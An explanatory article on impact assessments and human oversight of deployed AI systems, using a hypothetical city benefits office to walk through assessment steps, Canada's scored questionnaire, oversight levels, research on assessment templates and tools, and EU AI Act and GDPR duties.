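# Impact assessment and human oversight of AI systems in use

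## What are impact assessment and human oversight of an AI system?

Impact assessment and human oversight are two safeguards that organisations apply when they put an AI system into use. An impact assessment is a documented judgement of whom the system may harm, how severe and how likely the harm is, and what the organisation will do about it. Human oversight means that people watch the system in use and step in when it goes wrong. A third activity, post-deployment monitoring, is any measurement of the system and its effects after deployment. The three come up most often where a system helps decide something important about a person, such as a benefit, a diagnosis, a loan or a job.

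### A benefits office and its model

A hypothetical city office receives 10,000 benefit applications a year. Its staff cannot check them all, so a model scores each application and selects the 1,000 with the highest scores. The office holds payment on those while a caseworker asks for bank statements and other proof. It pays out on the other 9,000 without checking them.

The company that developed the model is the provider. The city office, which uses the model in its own work, is the deployer. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, makes the same distinction. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, recommend it even where that law does not apply, because the two organisations see different stages of a system's life. A city that built its own model would be both provider and deployer. The caseworkers who open the selected files every day are operators. An overseer is someone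 the office has assigned to watch the model's behaviour or outputs and to intervene. In this case, the overseer is a team leader who can cancel a selection. In a small office, one person may be both operator and overseer. The affected people are the applicants and the partners and children who live on the same money. Many of them will not know that a model was involved.

### Where impact assessment comes from

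Impact assessment began in environmental policy, when the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 made federal agencies study the consequences of large projects before going ahead. Lawsuits, further legislation and scholarship then widened the list of things to study. According to *Assembling Accountability*, a report from the New York research institute Data & Society, the impact statement for a single project may now cover chemical pollution, sediment in waterways, damage to archaeological sites, traffic and lost habitat. Assessors compare the expected outcomes with and without the project, such as how polluted a river would be in each case.

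Privacy impact assessments came next. A 2002 law requires US federal agencies to record how they collect, handle and protect personal information whenever they launch or change a process that uses it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) later required data protection impact assessments, which look at risks to people's rights and freedoms. Companies also began to commission human-rights impact assessments, usually from outside firms, to judge their own operations against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

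Impact assessment then spread to AI. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group, proposed that public agencies assess algorithms as part of buying them. Canada's Treasury Board then introduced a scored questionnaire for federal agencies, and a 2019 bill in the US Congress would have required larger companies to carry out assessments. According to *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025), the Dutch government built its Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment by broadening the data protection impact assessment. Under the AI Act, certain deployers of high-risk systems (those for uses, such as welfare, that the Act lists as needing special safeguards) must now carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA.

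These forms differ a good deal in who can act on the result. Data & Society describes impact assessment as a single process of documenting a project, evaluating its possible impacts and assigning responsibility for them. Environmental law assigns responsibility by separating the developer from the agency that passes judgement. A company that commissions its own human-rights assessment decides which findings to act on. If the benefits office sends its assessment only to the manager who bought the model, even a thorough assessment may give nobody outside the office the power to demand a change.

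### An impact is a stand-in for a harm

In impact assessment, the word "impact" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argue that an impact is a measurable proxy that institutions construct to compare and manage harms, which are what happens to people. In Data & Society's example of a hiring tool, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm would be unfair exclusion from the job. In environmental assessment, the impacts are measured changes in water, air and soil, and the harms are the illness and spoiled crops that people nearby live with.

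The benefits office could measure how often the model selects single parents whose applications are in order, and compare that rate with the rate for everyone else. The office would find it hard to manage the system without a number like this. But a mother who misses her rent because of a held payment counts the same in that rate as a man with savings who hardly notices the delay. And a woman who withdraws a valid application because she dreads the check does not count as an error.

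Metcalf and colleagues illustrate the gap with two cases. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a human-rights assessment of its role in Myanmar, where critics accused the platform of playing a key part in a conflict that drove some 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants worked through the recognised list of rights and recorded, under the right to security, that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts used to spread hate speech or incite violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants did not mention the refugee crisis itself.

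Their other case is closer to a benefits office. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania adopted a model to help staff decide which reports of child abuse need a visit. Because no clean data on abuse exist, the model instead predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether officials will place the child in foster care, both of which are actions by other people. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, whose criticism Metcalf and colleagues take up, objects that such a model can miss abuse that drew no official response, and that it carries forward any bias in earlier responses.

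Two hand-picked cases don't show how common the problem is, but its cause is clear enough. Assessors tend to measure what the organisation already records or what their tools already measure. Accuracy figures also don't capture the harm a system can do while working exactly as its makers intended. Data & Society give the example of face recognition, which may keep people away from a demonstration even if it never misidentifies anyone.

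To check whether an impact assessment has covered a system's harms, one needs a list of those harms, but the assessment is how that list is made. Metcalf and colleagues call this problem the "assessor's regress". They propose a process in which people with different kinds of expertise, including people the system affects, must agree that the list is good enough. They would do this in front of a body with the authority to order changes. Metcalf and colleagues accept that no such process will foresee every harm.

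### What human oversight consists of

Laws and policies often call for human oversight without specifying what the humans should do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which followed a 2025 seminar in Germany for computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They define oversight as deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They consider oversight effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

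Under that last clause, a team leader who reads every selection but never prevents a bad outcome has not overseen the model effectively. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU institutions' own use of personal data, takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and should not become a way to deflect accountability.

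Gaube and colleagues divide the setting into two layers. The task layer contains the work of choosing applications to check, the model that chooses them, the caseworkers who use its selections, and the office's rules and deadlines. The oversight layer contains the people who watch the task layer, any software that helps them, and the rules they work under. Overseers repeatedly monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then watch what their intervention has changed. They monitor the caseworkers and the deadlines as well as the model. If a backlog pushes caseworkers to accept selections without proper scrutiny, the task layer has a fault even if the model is performing perfectly.

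The oversight layer usually needs at least three levels. In the benefits office they might look like this:

| Level | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Team leader | Single selections, before the applicant suffers from a wrong one | Cancel a selection and release the payment |
| Systemic | Data analyst | Selections and errors over months, by group of applicant | Have the model adjusted, retrained or stopped |
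| Compliance | Legal officer | Complaints, and problems that the other two report | Require changes, or suspend use |

Overseers at different levels can detect different problems. A team leader looking at a single parent's file cannot tell that the model selects single parents too often, because that pattern appears only across many files. The analyst can see the pattern, but too late for the families already affected. People at each level therefore have to report to the other levels and know which job is theirs. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for an AI system that scores job interviews, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other. They also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These were exercises on paper and did not measure whether overseers who work this way catch more errors.

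Effective oversight can have three aims, each harder to reach than the one before. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, the EDPS suggests that a welfare system might send an application straight to a caseworker when income records contradict the declared income. It cautions against assuming this will happen, because many systems cannot detect when they have reached the limit of their competence. The second aim is error detection, in which the overseer has to notice that an ordinary-looking output is wrong and decide whether to override it. Gaube and colleagues call the most ambitious aim synergy, in which people overrule the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. Synergy is harder because overseers can also make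 false overrides, replacing correct outputs with wrong ones, and enough of these can cancel the benefit of the errors they catch.

### In, on and over the loop

An older set of terms, rooted in aviation and the debate over autonomous weapons, describes the person's role. A person *in* the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A person *on* the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can stop or correct it. A person *over* the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its results in aggregate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a typical weakness in each role: approval becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high, the watcher's attention fades, and aggregate review reveals harm to an individual late.

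Writers use these terms loosely. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance from Singapore's data protection commission, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms. Baum and Laux instead classify the person's role by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is a switch and is on the loop. This test treats a system that acts once a human approves as different in kind from one that acts unless a human objects in time, even though the two may look similar on a scale of automation.

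The test is useful because the answer can change from one step of a process to the next. The benefits office cannot refuse a selected applicant until a caseworker has decided, so the caseworker is in the loop for refusals. But the selection, the accompanying hold on the payment, and the release of the other 9,000 payments all take effect before anyone has looked. The office has at most someone on the loop for those steps, so telling the public that "a human is in the loop" would describe only part of its process. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase on similar grounds, because it implies a safety that the arrangement may not provide.

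Being in the loop also does not by itself make someone an overseer. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on every file without judging it is a necessary part of the process but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux see a tension even for conscientious staff, because a person who helps run a process lacks distance from it. If the office has nobody else to do the real-time oversight, they would rely on an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level to provide that distance.

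### How assessment, oversight and monitoring depend on one another

How much oversight a system needs depends on the possible harms identified in its impact assessment. PDPC propose choosing the degree of human involvement mainly by the probability and severity of harm. Their example of light oversight is Grab, a ride-hailing company whose model makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. People could not review each allocation, and a poor one seldom hurts anyone, so Grab lets the model make them without human involvement and reviews the model as a whole. In a checklist for EU institutions, EDPS (2026) likewise ask for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's rights is high.

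The assessment also depends on oversight. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) states that a FRIA must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight. Deployers therefore often promise oversight as the remedy for the risks they identify. Suppose the benefits office writes that its model may wrongly select single parents, and that caseworkers will clear any such case within a week. The office is then making a prediction about its staff as well as its model. The prediction about staff is no more reliable, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it.

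The office monitors the system to find out whether either prediction was right. After six months it might discover that the model wrongly selects single parents twice as often as other applicants, and that clearing a wrong selection takes five weeks. It would then have to revise both the assessment and the oversight, because the risk was real and the remedy is failing. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends that organisations track errors, discriminatory outcomes, workload and complaints during use, and update the assessment after any material change in the model, the provider or the context. Complaints are especially useful because they can reveal harms that nobody anticipated. But the office will not learn about the harm to the woman who withdrew her application unless someone there asks why people withdraw.

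## How is an impact assessment carried out before deployment?

An assessment team starts from a description of the system and works towards a decision on whether to use it and under what conditions. Official forms differ in wording and order but cover much the same steps. The city benefits office from the earlier example wants a model to select 1,000 of its 10,000 yearly applications for checking, and it would go through the steps roughly as follows.

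### The steps in the benefits office

The office first decides whether its model needs an assessment. A legal or compliance officer usually does this screening and needs only about a page on what the model does and which decisions it feeds into. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Canada's federal rules cover any system that makes or supports a decision at any point in the process, even if an officer takes the final decision. They therefore also cover a model that only helps caseworkers who make every refusal themselves. In the EU, Article 27 of the AI Act determines which deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

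The manager who wants the model then describes its purpose and setting. The provider can supply part of the evidence, such as what data it trained the model on and how accurate the model was in tests. The office has to supply the rest. The model only produces scores, but the office's rule that a high score stops a payment can leave someone without rent money, and the provider may not know about that rule. The description should also cover how caseworkers pick files today, since otherwise nobody can judge what the model would change. Few managers know all this themselves, so the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* comes with advice to use a team that knows the service, its clients, the data and the system's design.

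To list the affected groups, the office needs someone who knows the applicants, such as an experienced caseworker, and an analyst who can break down past applications by age, household and language. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, separate active stakeholders, who build or run a system, from passive ones, who may feel its effects without contributing to it. Passive stakeholders are easier to forget, and here they include the applicants' children, who appear in the records only as a number on a form.

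The team then lists the possible harms to each group and explains how the system could cause them. An entry such as "The office holds a single parent's valid payment for three weeks and she misses her rent" is more useful than "Risk of bias", which is too vague to act on, because it identifies the group affected, the cause and a delay that someone could shorten. For evidence, the team uses complaints about earlier checks, incidents in other cities, and conversations with applicants and debt advisers.

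The analyst estimates how likely the harm is. Past checks are a misleading source for this because they cover only the files that caseworkers already found suspicious, so they don't show how many of the other applications were in order. A better method is to draw 1,000 of last year's applications at random, have caseworkers check every one, and see which the model would have selected. Suppose 150 of them came from single parents, and the model would have selected 18 of those even though they were valid. That is a rate of 12%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 18%. If 1,500 single parents apply each year, the office should expect to hold between about 115 and 275 of their valid payments annually.

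The team cannot settle severity from a sample in the same way. It can find out how long a check takes, how many applicants have savings and how quickly local landlords act on missed rent. But it still has to judge how bad a three-week delay is for a family with nothing else to live on, and whether a later payment undoes the damage. A welfare lawyer or a debt adviser is better placed to judge this than the analyst.

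Each safeguard then needs a named person to carry it out and some reason to think it will work. For example, the office promises to clear every wrong selection within a week. A thousand selections a year is about 20 a week, and at three hours each they would take 60 hours, the working week of nearly two caseworkers. If the budget covers only one, the office can't keep its promise. Paying part of the benefit during the check might protect families better and need fewer staff.

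After choosing safeguards, the team estimates the harm again to find the remaining risk. The model would still select the same valid applications, but the families would wait days instead of weeks and have some money in the meantime. Someone who has the authority to refuse and whose career does not depend on the project, perhaps the city's director of social services, should decide whether catching more invalid claims justifies the remaining harm. The legal officer then publishes the assessment, leaving out details that would help people cheat.

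Publishing impact assessments can help the people an AI system affects. For a report that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute republished, the World Privacy Forum interviewed a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the government's published assessments to learn how the immigration agency uses algorithms on the lawyer's clients.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments do much of this work in an online form that converts their answers into points. They fill it in at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the second result. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to manage the risk. The Government of Canada divides the risk points as follows:

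| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, clients served) | 10 | 22 |
| System (capabilities, who built it) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning) | 9 | 15 |
| Decision (what kind of decision it supports) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (on rights, health, income and so on) | 20 | 52 |
| Data (personal information, quality, security) | 16 | 55 |
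| Total | 65 | 169 |

The total, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) is anything above 75%.

Suppose the benefits office were a federal department and its answers came to 93 points, or 55% of the maximum, which would put its model at Level III. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 62, takes 15% off its risk score. This would lower the office's score to 79, or about 47%, and move the model to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the office would get no reduction and the model would stay at Level III.

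That one point matters because a table in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the safeguards for each level. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. In both the 2023 version and the draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the main difference between the two levels is that a human must make the final decision at Level III, while the system may decide without direct human involvement at Level II. Both versions also require the deputy head, a department's most senior official, to approve a Level III system. For a Level II system, the draft requires approval only from an assistant deputy minister, and the 2023 version requires none. Outside experts would review the system at either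 level, since the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires this at every level above the lowest.

Scoring has advantages. It is quick, and two teams that give the same answers get the same result. Once the level is known, a department has little room to bargain over its safeguards. Outsiders can look up which answers led to the level, and anyone who thinks a question carries too much weight can challenge that weight publicly. The Treasury Board's staff have revised the scoring since the first version.

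Adding up the scores lets low scores in one area offset a high score in another. A system with the worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions, and no points anywhere else, would score 31% and land at Level II. No real system would score like that, but the example shows how far the other areas can dilute serious effects on people. The questions about data carry slightly more weight than those about impact. Mitigation points are interchangeable too. The measures for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy are together worth 67 points, so a department could earn the full reduction without any points for consultation.

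The instructions tell a team that does not know an answer to pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it means choosing the answer that indicates the least risk. An office that has never looked into how a held payment affects single parents could therefore receive a lower impact level than one that has looked and found a problem.

Published scores can also be hard to compare. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that sorts employment-insurance work lists a risk score of 30 and Level I, which meant no outside review and no notice to clients. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a similar system, which picks out claims where a recalculation is likely to change the benefit, lists a lower score, 27, but a higher level, II. Both scores would fall in Level I under the current maximum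 of 169. The most likely explanation is that the two teams used different versions of the questionnaire, so points from different years are not comparable.

### Open-ended assessments

In the Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch), people from different parts of an organisation meet to discuss why they want an algorithm, what data and model it will use, and what staff will do with its output. They write down their answers, and the assessment produces no score. For each fundamental right that the system might affect, they then discuss how seriously the system would interfere with it, whether the system would achieve its aim, whether a milder measure would do as well, and whether the aim justifies the interference.

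Asking whether a milder measure would work could stop the benefits office's project. Most faulty applications may lack a payslip, for example, and a reminder letter would fix them without delaying anyone's payment. Canada's form requires departments to explain why they want to automate, but no score rules a system out. A high score only adds conditions and requires approval from a more senior official.

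A middle way is to rate the risk to each right separately, without adding the ratings into one total. Mantelero (2024) proposes this method in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* and calls the design of a workable FRIA model the "elephant in the room" of the AI Act. Assessors rate likelihood by combining the probability of the harm with how many of the people concerned are exposed to it. They rate severity by combining the gravity of the harm with the effort a person would need to overcome it. Because ratings for different rights are not combined, strong privacy protection cannot make up for discrimination against single parents.

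The result of an open-ended assessment depends heavily on who takes part. Two teams may reach different conclusions about the same model, and an auditor will struggle to tell which of them did the job badly. A department that wants a project to go ahead can also write a fluent justification for it without having to meet any threshold.

ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard for AI impact assessments, gives guidance on when to assess a system, whom to involve and what to document. An organisation can follow it with or without a score, so it does not settle the choice between the two designs. A related standard, ISO 42001, requires organisations that adopt it to assess how their AI systems may affect individuals and societies.

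### What happens when people fill in the templates

Very few organisations have tested their templates before releasing them. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) describe an early test of three templates (Canada's, Microsoft's, and one from a council of US federal technology chiefs) with 38 university students. The students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of the users. Each team had 80 minutes to fill in one template for an imaginary video chatbot, which either talked to anyone about anything or interviewed job applicants.

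Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Some also listed problems that no student had named beforehand, such as job losses among people who would never use the chatbot. Five students listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and all five had used Microsoft's template, which includes a prompt about it. Several students who had the US template worried about children, and no other template had a question about them. People seem to find the harms that a form mentions, so a gap in the form is serious. The study was small, though, and had no comparison group that discussed the product for 80 minutes without a template.

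Staff with deadlines may also be less likely than students in a class to follow instructions. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that had put considerable effort into templates and training for responsible AI. Its data scientists largely ignored them. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation in a design template, and one team filled in its assessments after the work was over, solely to show clients that it had complied. The study covered only one organisation, but its findings are plausible.

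Nahar and colleagues then tried to make the task more engaging by having a language model write short stories about unexpected harms from a practitioner's own product. In one story, maintenance software postpones repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the lift eventually traps the one employee who depends on it. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary examples, and added five times as many new categories of harm. The stories may well lengthen the list of harms, but because they were designed to be surprising and severe, they could also draw attention away from dull, common harms such as a late payment.

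Two other groups designed templates with the people who would use them. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) revised a report template through five versions with the help of 14 practitioners and 6 compliance experts. Another eight practitioners and five experts then read a finished report on an app for workplace meetings and judged it more complete and broader than a report in the usual format. They rated both reports highly on suitability for other uses and readers.

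Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, developed an impact assessment form with 25 industry researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or responsible computing. Fifteen interns then used it for a week, with mixed results. The earlier interviews are probably the more useful part of the study. In them, the researchers described workplaces that reward speed and innovation and offer little support for reflecting on impact, conditions that better wording on a form will not change.

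### Software that suggests harms

If people mostly find what a form points them to, a tool that points to more things should help. AHA! uses a language model to generate examples of how a system's failures could affect different groups of people. Farsight finds news reports of past incidents worded similarly to the instructions a developer writes for a language model. It also lets the developer explore and edit suggested uses, affected people and harms.

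In ECHO, Tantalaki and colleagues start from the causes of harm, describing specific biases in short scenarios, such as a diagnostic model trained on too few patients from some group. Human participants and a language model then mark which harms they expect for each kind of stakeholder, and the answers go into a grid. The patterns differed between medical diagnosis and hiring, which is a reason to distrust any general list of harms. However, the grid shows only what people and a language model consider plausible.

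Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) collected 2,034 reported AI incidents and 10,443 AI products for *RiskLens*, another tool that draws on past incidents. For each new product, the software ranks the incidents by how well they match it on both the text of their descriptions and eight features, such as the technology, the field of use and the target users. It shows the top five, along with scenarios of how something similar could happen again. Judges preferred its recommendations to those of a generic baseline 86.2% of the time, and 85.3% of the time for products that appeared in the 20 months after its training data. Tang and colleagues then watched 21 people using the tool, all of them familiar with AI, and added 13 features they had found missing, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, after which the preference rate rose to 91.4%.

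A language model judged these comparisons, and a sample of its judgments was checked against human opinion. The ranking model was trained on relevance ratings by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A high preference rate therefore shows mainly that language models rate the recommended incidents as relevant. A collection of incidents is also a poor guide to how likely harm is, because it contains only reported failures. It omits systems that ran without trouble and harms that nobody reports, such as harm to an applicant who quietly withdraws.

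All these studies of templates and tools measured what people list, how long they spend on it, or which output people or a language model rated as better. None followed a system into use to see which of the listed harms happened. A longer list gives an office more to check, but it doesn't show that a team has better foresight, since a list of 40 entries may miss the most important harm while a list of five includes it.

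### Asking the people affected

Applicants know things about held payments that are not in any form or database. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, set up in 2023, has tried out assessments built around such knowledge with the city of San José in California, a South African project that supports victims of gender-based violence, and a wellness company in San Francisco. An organisation using the lab's toolkit works out which community groups to approach, runs a session of up to 90 minutes on how AI works, and then holds another about the system, in which people talk about their hopes and worries. The organisation writes up the results, ideally for publication, and reports back to the participants. Data & Society suggests in its starter guide that an organisation without a large technical team can base its whole assessment on such conversations. That seems too optimistic for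 the benefits office, since conversations would not have produced the estimate of 115 to 275 held payments.

San José was testing software that recognises objects in street images, including potholes, illegally dumped rubbish, blocked bike lanes, and tents and vehicles that people were living in. A city official told Governing, a US magazine on state and local government, that the aim was to know where to send outreach teams for homeless people, and that the department was sharing nothing with the police during the pilot. The software identified lived-in motorhomes with about 70% accuracy, but lived-in cars with only 10% to 15% accuracy.

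A technical assessor would ask for those figures to be improved. The residents in the assessment saw a different danger, that the system could help to criminalise homelessness. Better accuracy would make that worse, because a perfect detector would give the city a complete map of where people sleep in their cars. In December 2023, the City of San José issued rules on the use of the pilot's data, but such rules do not settle whether a city should be searching for these vehicles at all. In the other two pilots, participants without AI expertise also raised dangers that a technical audit would probably miss. They said that the South African system might retraumatise survivors of violence, and that users might come to depend on a wellness chatbot.

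The residents had no power over the outcome. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* recounts that the city's digital privacy office had brought in the researchers, who had heard residents' concerns, before a newspaper article about the pilot caused a public outcry. Data & Society credits the journalism with helping to change the programme's scope. Nobody can tell whether the assessment alone would have achieved this, and the researchers warn that findings have influence when backed by the press or a legal mandate, but otherwise risk becoming symbolic.

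Consultation also reaches only the people who attend. A single parent with two jobs is unlikely to spend an evening at city hall, and an applicant who fears the office has good reason to avoid its meetings. The office could instead reach people through a food bank or a tenants' group, as the toolkit's use of community organisations implies, and could pay them for their time. It would also have to hold the sessions before it signs a contract with the provider, while it can still easily drop the model. Amsterdam presented its welfare algorithm to a council of citizens, who could object to the whole idea.

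## What does the law require, and do organisations comply?

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on assessing and overseeing AI systems, but most of them do not apply until December 2027, so evidence on compliance has to come from elsewhere. New York City has required employers to publish audits of their hiring software since 2023, but few have done so.

### What the provider and the deployer each have to do

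The Act reserves its main duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams, rates borrowers or helps a public authority decide on benefits.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, test the system against thresholds it chose beforehand, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. These duties continue throughout the system's life, but they cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. The company behind the benefits model could reduce how often the model selects valid applications from single parents. But it has no say in the city's rule that a selection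 stops the payment, or in how many caseworkers the city employs. Reducing the three-week delays therefore falls largely to the city, as the deployer.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret an output, override it and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. It can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many files a caseworker has to clear in a day. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and immigration authorities from this requirement where they consider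 it disproportionate.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the people affected that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The article leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff, and does not specify how many files one overseer may handle or how much time each file should get. According to a practitioner's article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams tend to treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight.

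Staff who use a system but do not oversee it now have weaker protection against poor training. The Act used to require organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended this duty, so organisations now have to take measures that support such understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a commentary by a European civil-liberties organisation, warns that operators may lack the skill or confidence to challenge a system's decisions. This worry seems overstated for designated overseers, because Article 26 still requires them to have competence and training, but it has more force for ordinary caseworkers.

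### Who must carry out a FRIA

Fewer deployers have to carry out a FRIA than have to assign overseers. *Article 27* applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. The benefits office and a bank that scores borrowers both have to do a FRIA, but a supermarket chain that uses AI to reject job applicants does not, even though its system is high-risk.

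The assessment has six required parts:

- how the deployer will use the system in its own processes;
- for how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect;
- what specific harms those groups may suffer;
- how the deployer will implement human oversight;
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The deployer must finish the impact assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. It then sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks AI products. Public bodies must also enter a summary in an EU database.

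Under Article 27, nobody has to approve the assessment, and the deployer does not have to judge the remaining risk acceptable, although Article 9 requires this of the provider. The benefits office could report that its model will delay rent money for 200 families, describe a complaints procedure and go ahead, unless another law stops it. It also has no duty to consult those families. CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025).

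The penalties are also uneven. The Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a deployer that breaches Article 26, but does not include Article 27 among the provisions these fines cover. The penalty for a missing FRIA will mostly depend on national law, and each country decides whether and how much to fine public authorities.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, hiring and credit. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that the technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Both problems were real, and a provider cannot easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. The case for delaying the FRIA is weaker, since public bodies in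 the Netherlands and Canada were already doing comparable assessments without such standards.

The high-risk rules do not apply to a model that a provider sells before the new date and leaves essentially unchanged in design, and the provider may go on selling copies of it. A bank could therefore keep an old credit-scoring model for years without doing a FRIA. Public authorities, however, have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by European digital-rights groups, objects that this exemption rewards providers for rushing systems onto the market before December 2027. The incentive is clear, but nobody can yet tell how many providers will act on it.

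*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published by the European Commission on 16 November 2026, invited comments until 15 January 2027 and asked deployers to volunteer to test the draft on one of their own systems. The template is a questionnaire that follows the six parts of Article 27, and a draft notice explains who has to fill it in and when. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final. Testing it with deployers first is a good idea, and few templates get such a trial. The trial's value will depend on whether testers look for harms the template misses or only for confusing questions.

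### The overlap with data protection law

The benefits office will usually have to do a data protection impact assessment as well. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one where the processing of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Those risks include discrimination and hardship as well as data leaks, but according to EDRi, most organisations concentrate on data security. A typical assessment would deal with who can open an applicant's bank statements and when the office deletes them, but it might never mention that someone wrongly refused benefits could be unable to pay the rent.

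The AI Act originally required the FRIA to "complement" the data protection assessment. Since July, a deployer may instead refer to relevant sections of that assessment, or copy them in, where they already meet a requirement of Article 27. EDRi fears that some deployers will claim that the data protection assessment covers everything and skip the FRIA. The wording does not allow this, but the authority would notice only if someone there read both documents. ECNL had recommended cross-references, which save deployers from describing the same database twice, and was relieved that lawmakers did not let the data protection assessment replace the FRIA entirely.

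Article 22 of the GDPR instead gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, all with safeguards. For contracts and consent, the safeguards include the right to have a human intervene. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling made it harder for organisations to maintain their long-held assumption that a human signature at the end took them outside the article.

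By the same reasoning, the benefits office could not avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker approve whatever the model suggests. Its automatic hold on payments is even more likely to fall under the article, because nobody looks at the file before the money stops. The office might argue that a short delay is not a significant effect, but that would be hard to defend if the delay affected a family facing eviction. If a caseworker carefully reviewed every hold before it took effect, Article 22 would probably not apply. The office would still have to carry out a FRIA, because the AI Act also covers systems that only assist a human decision.

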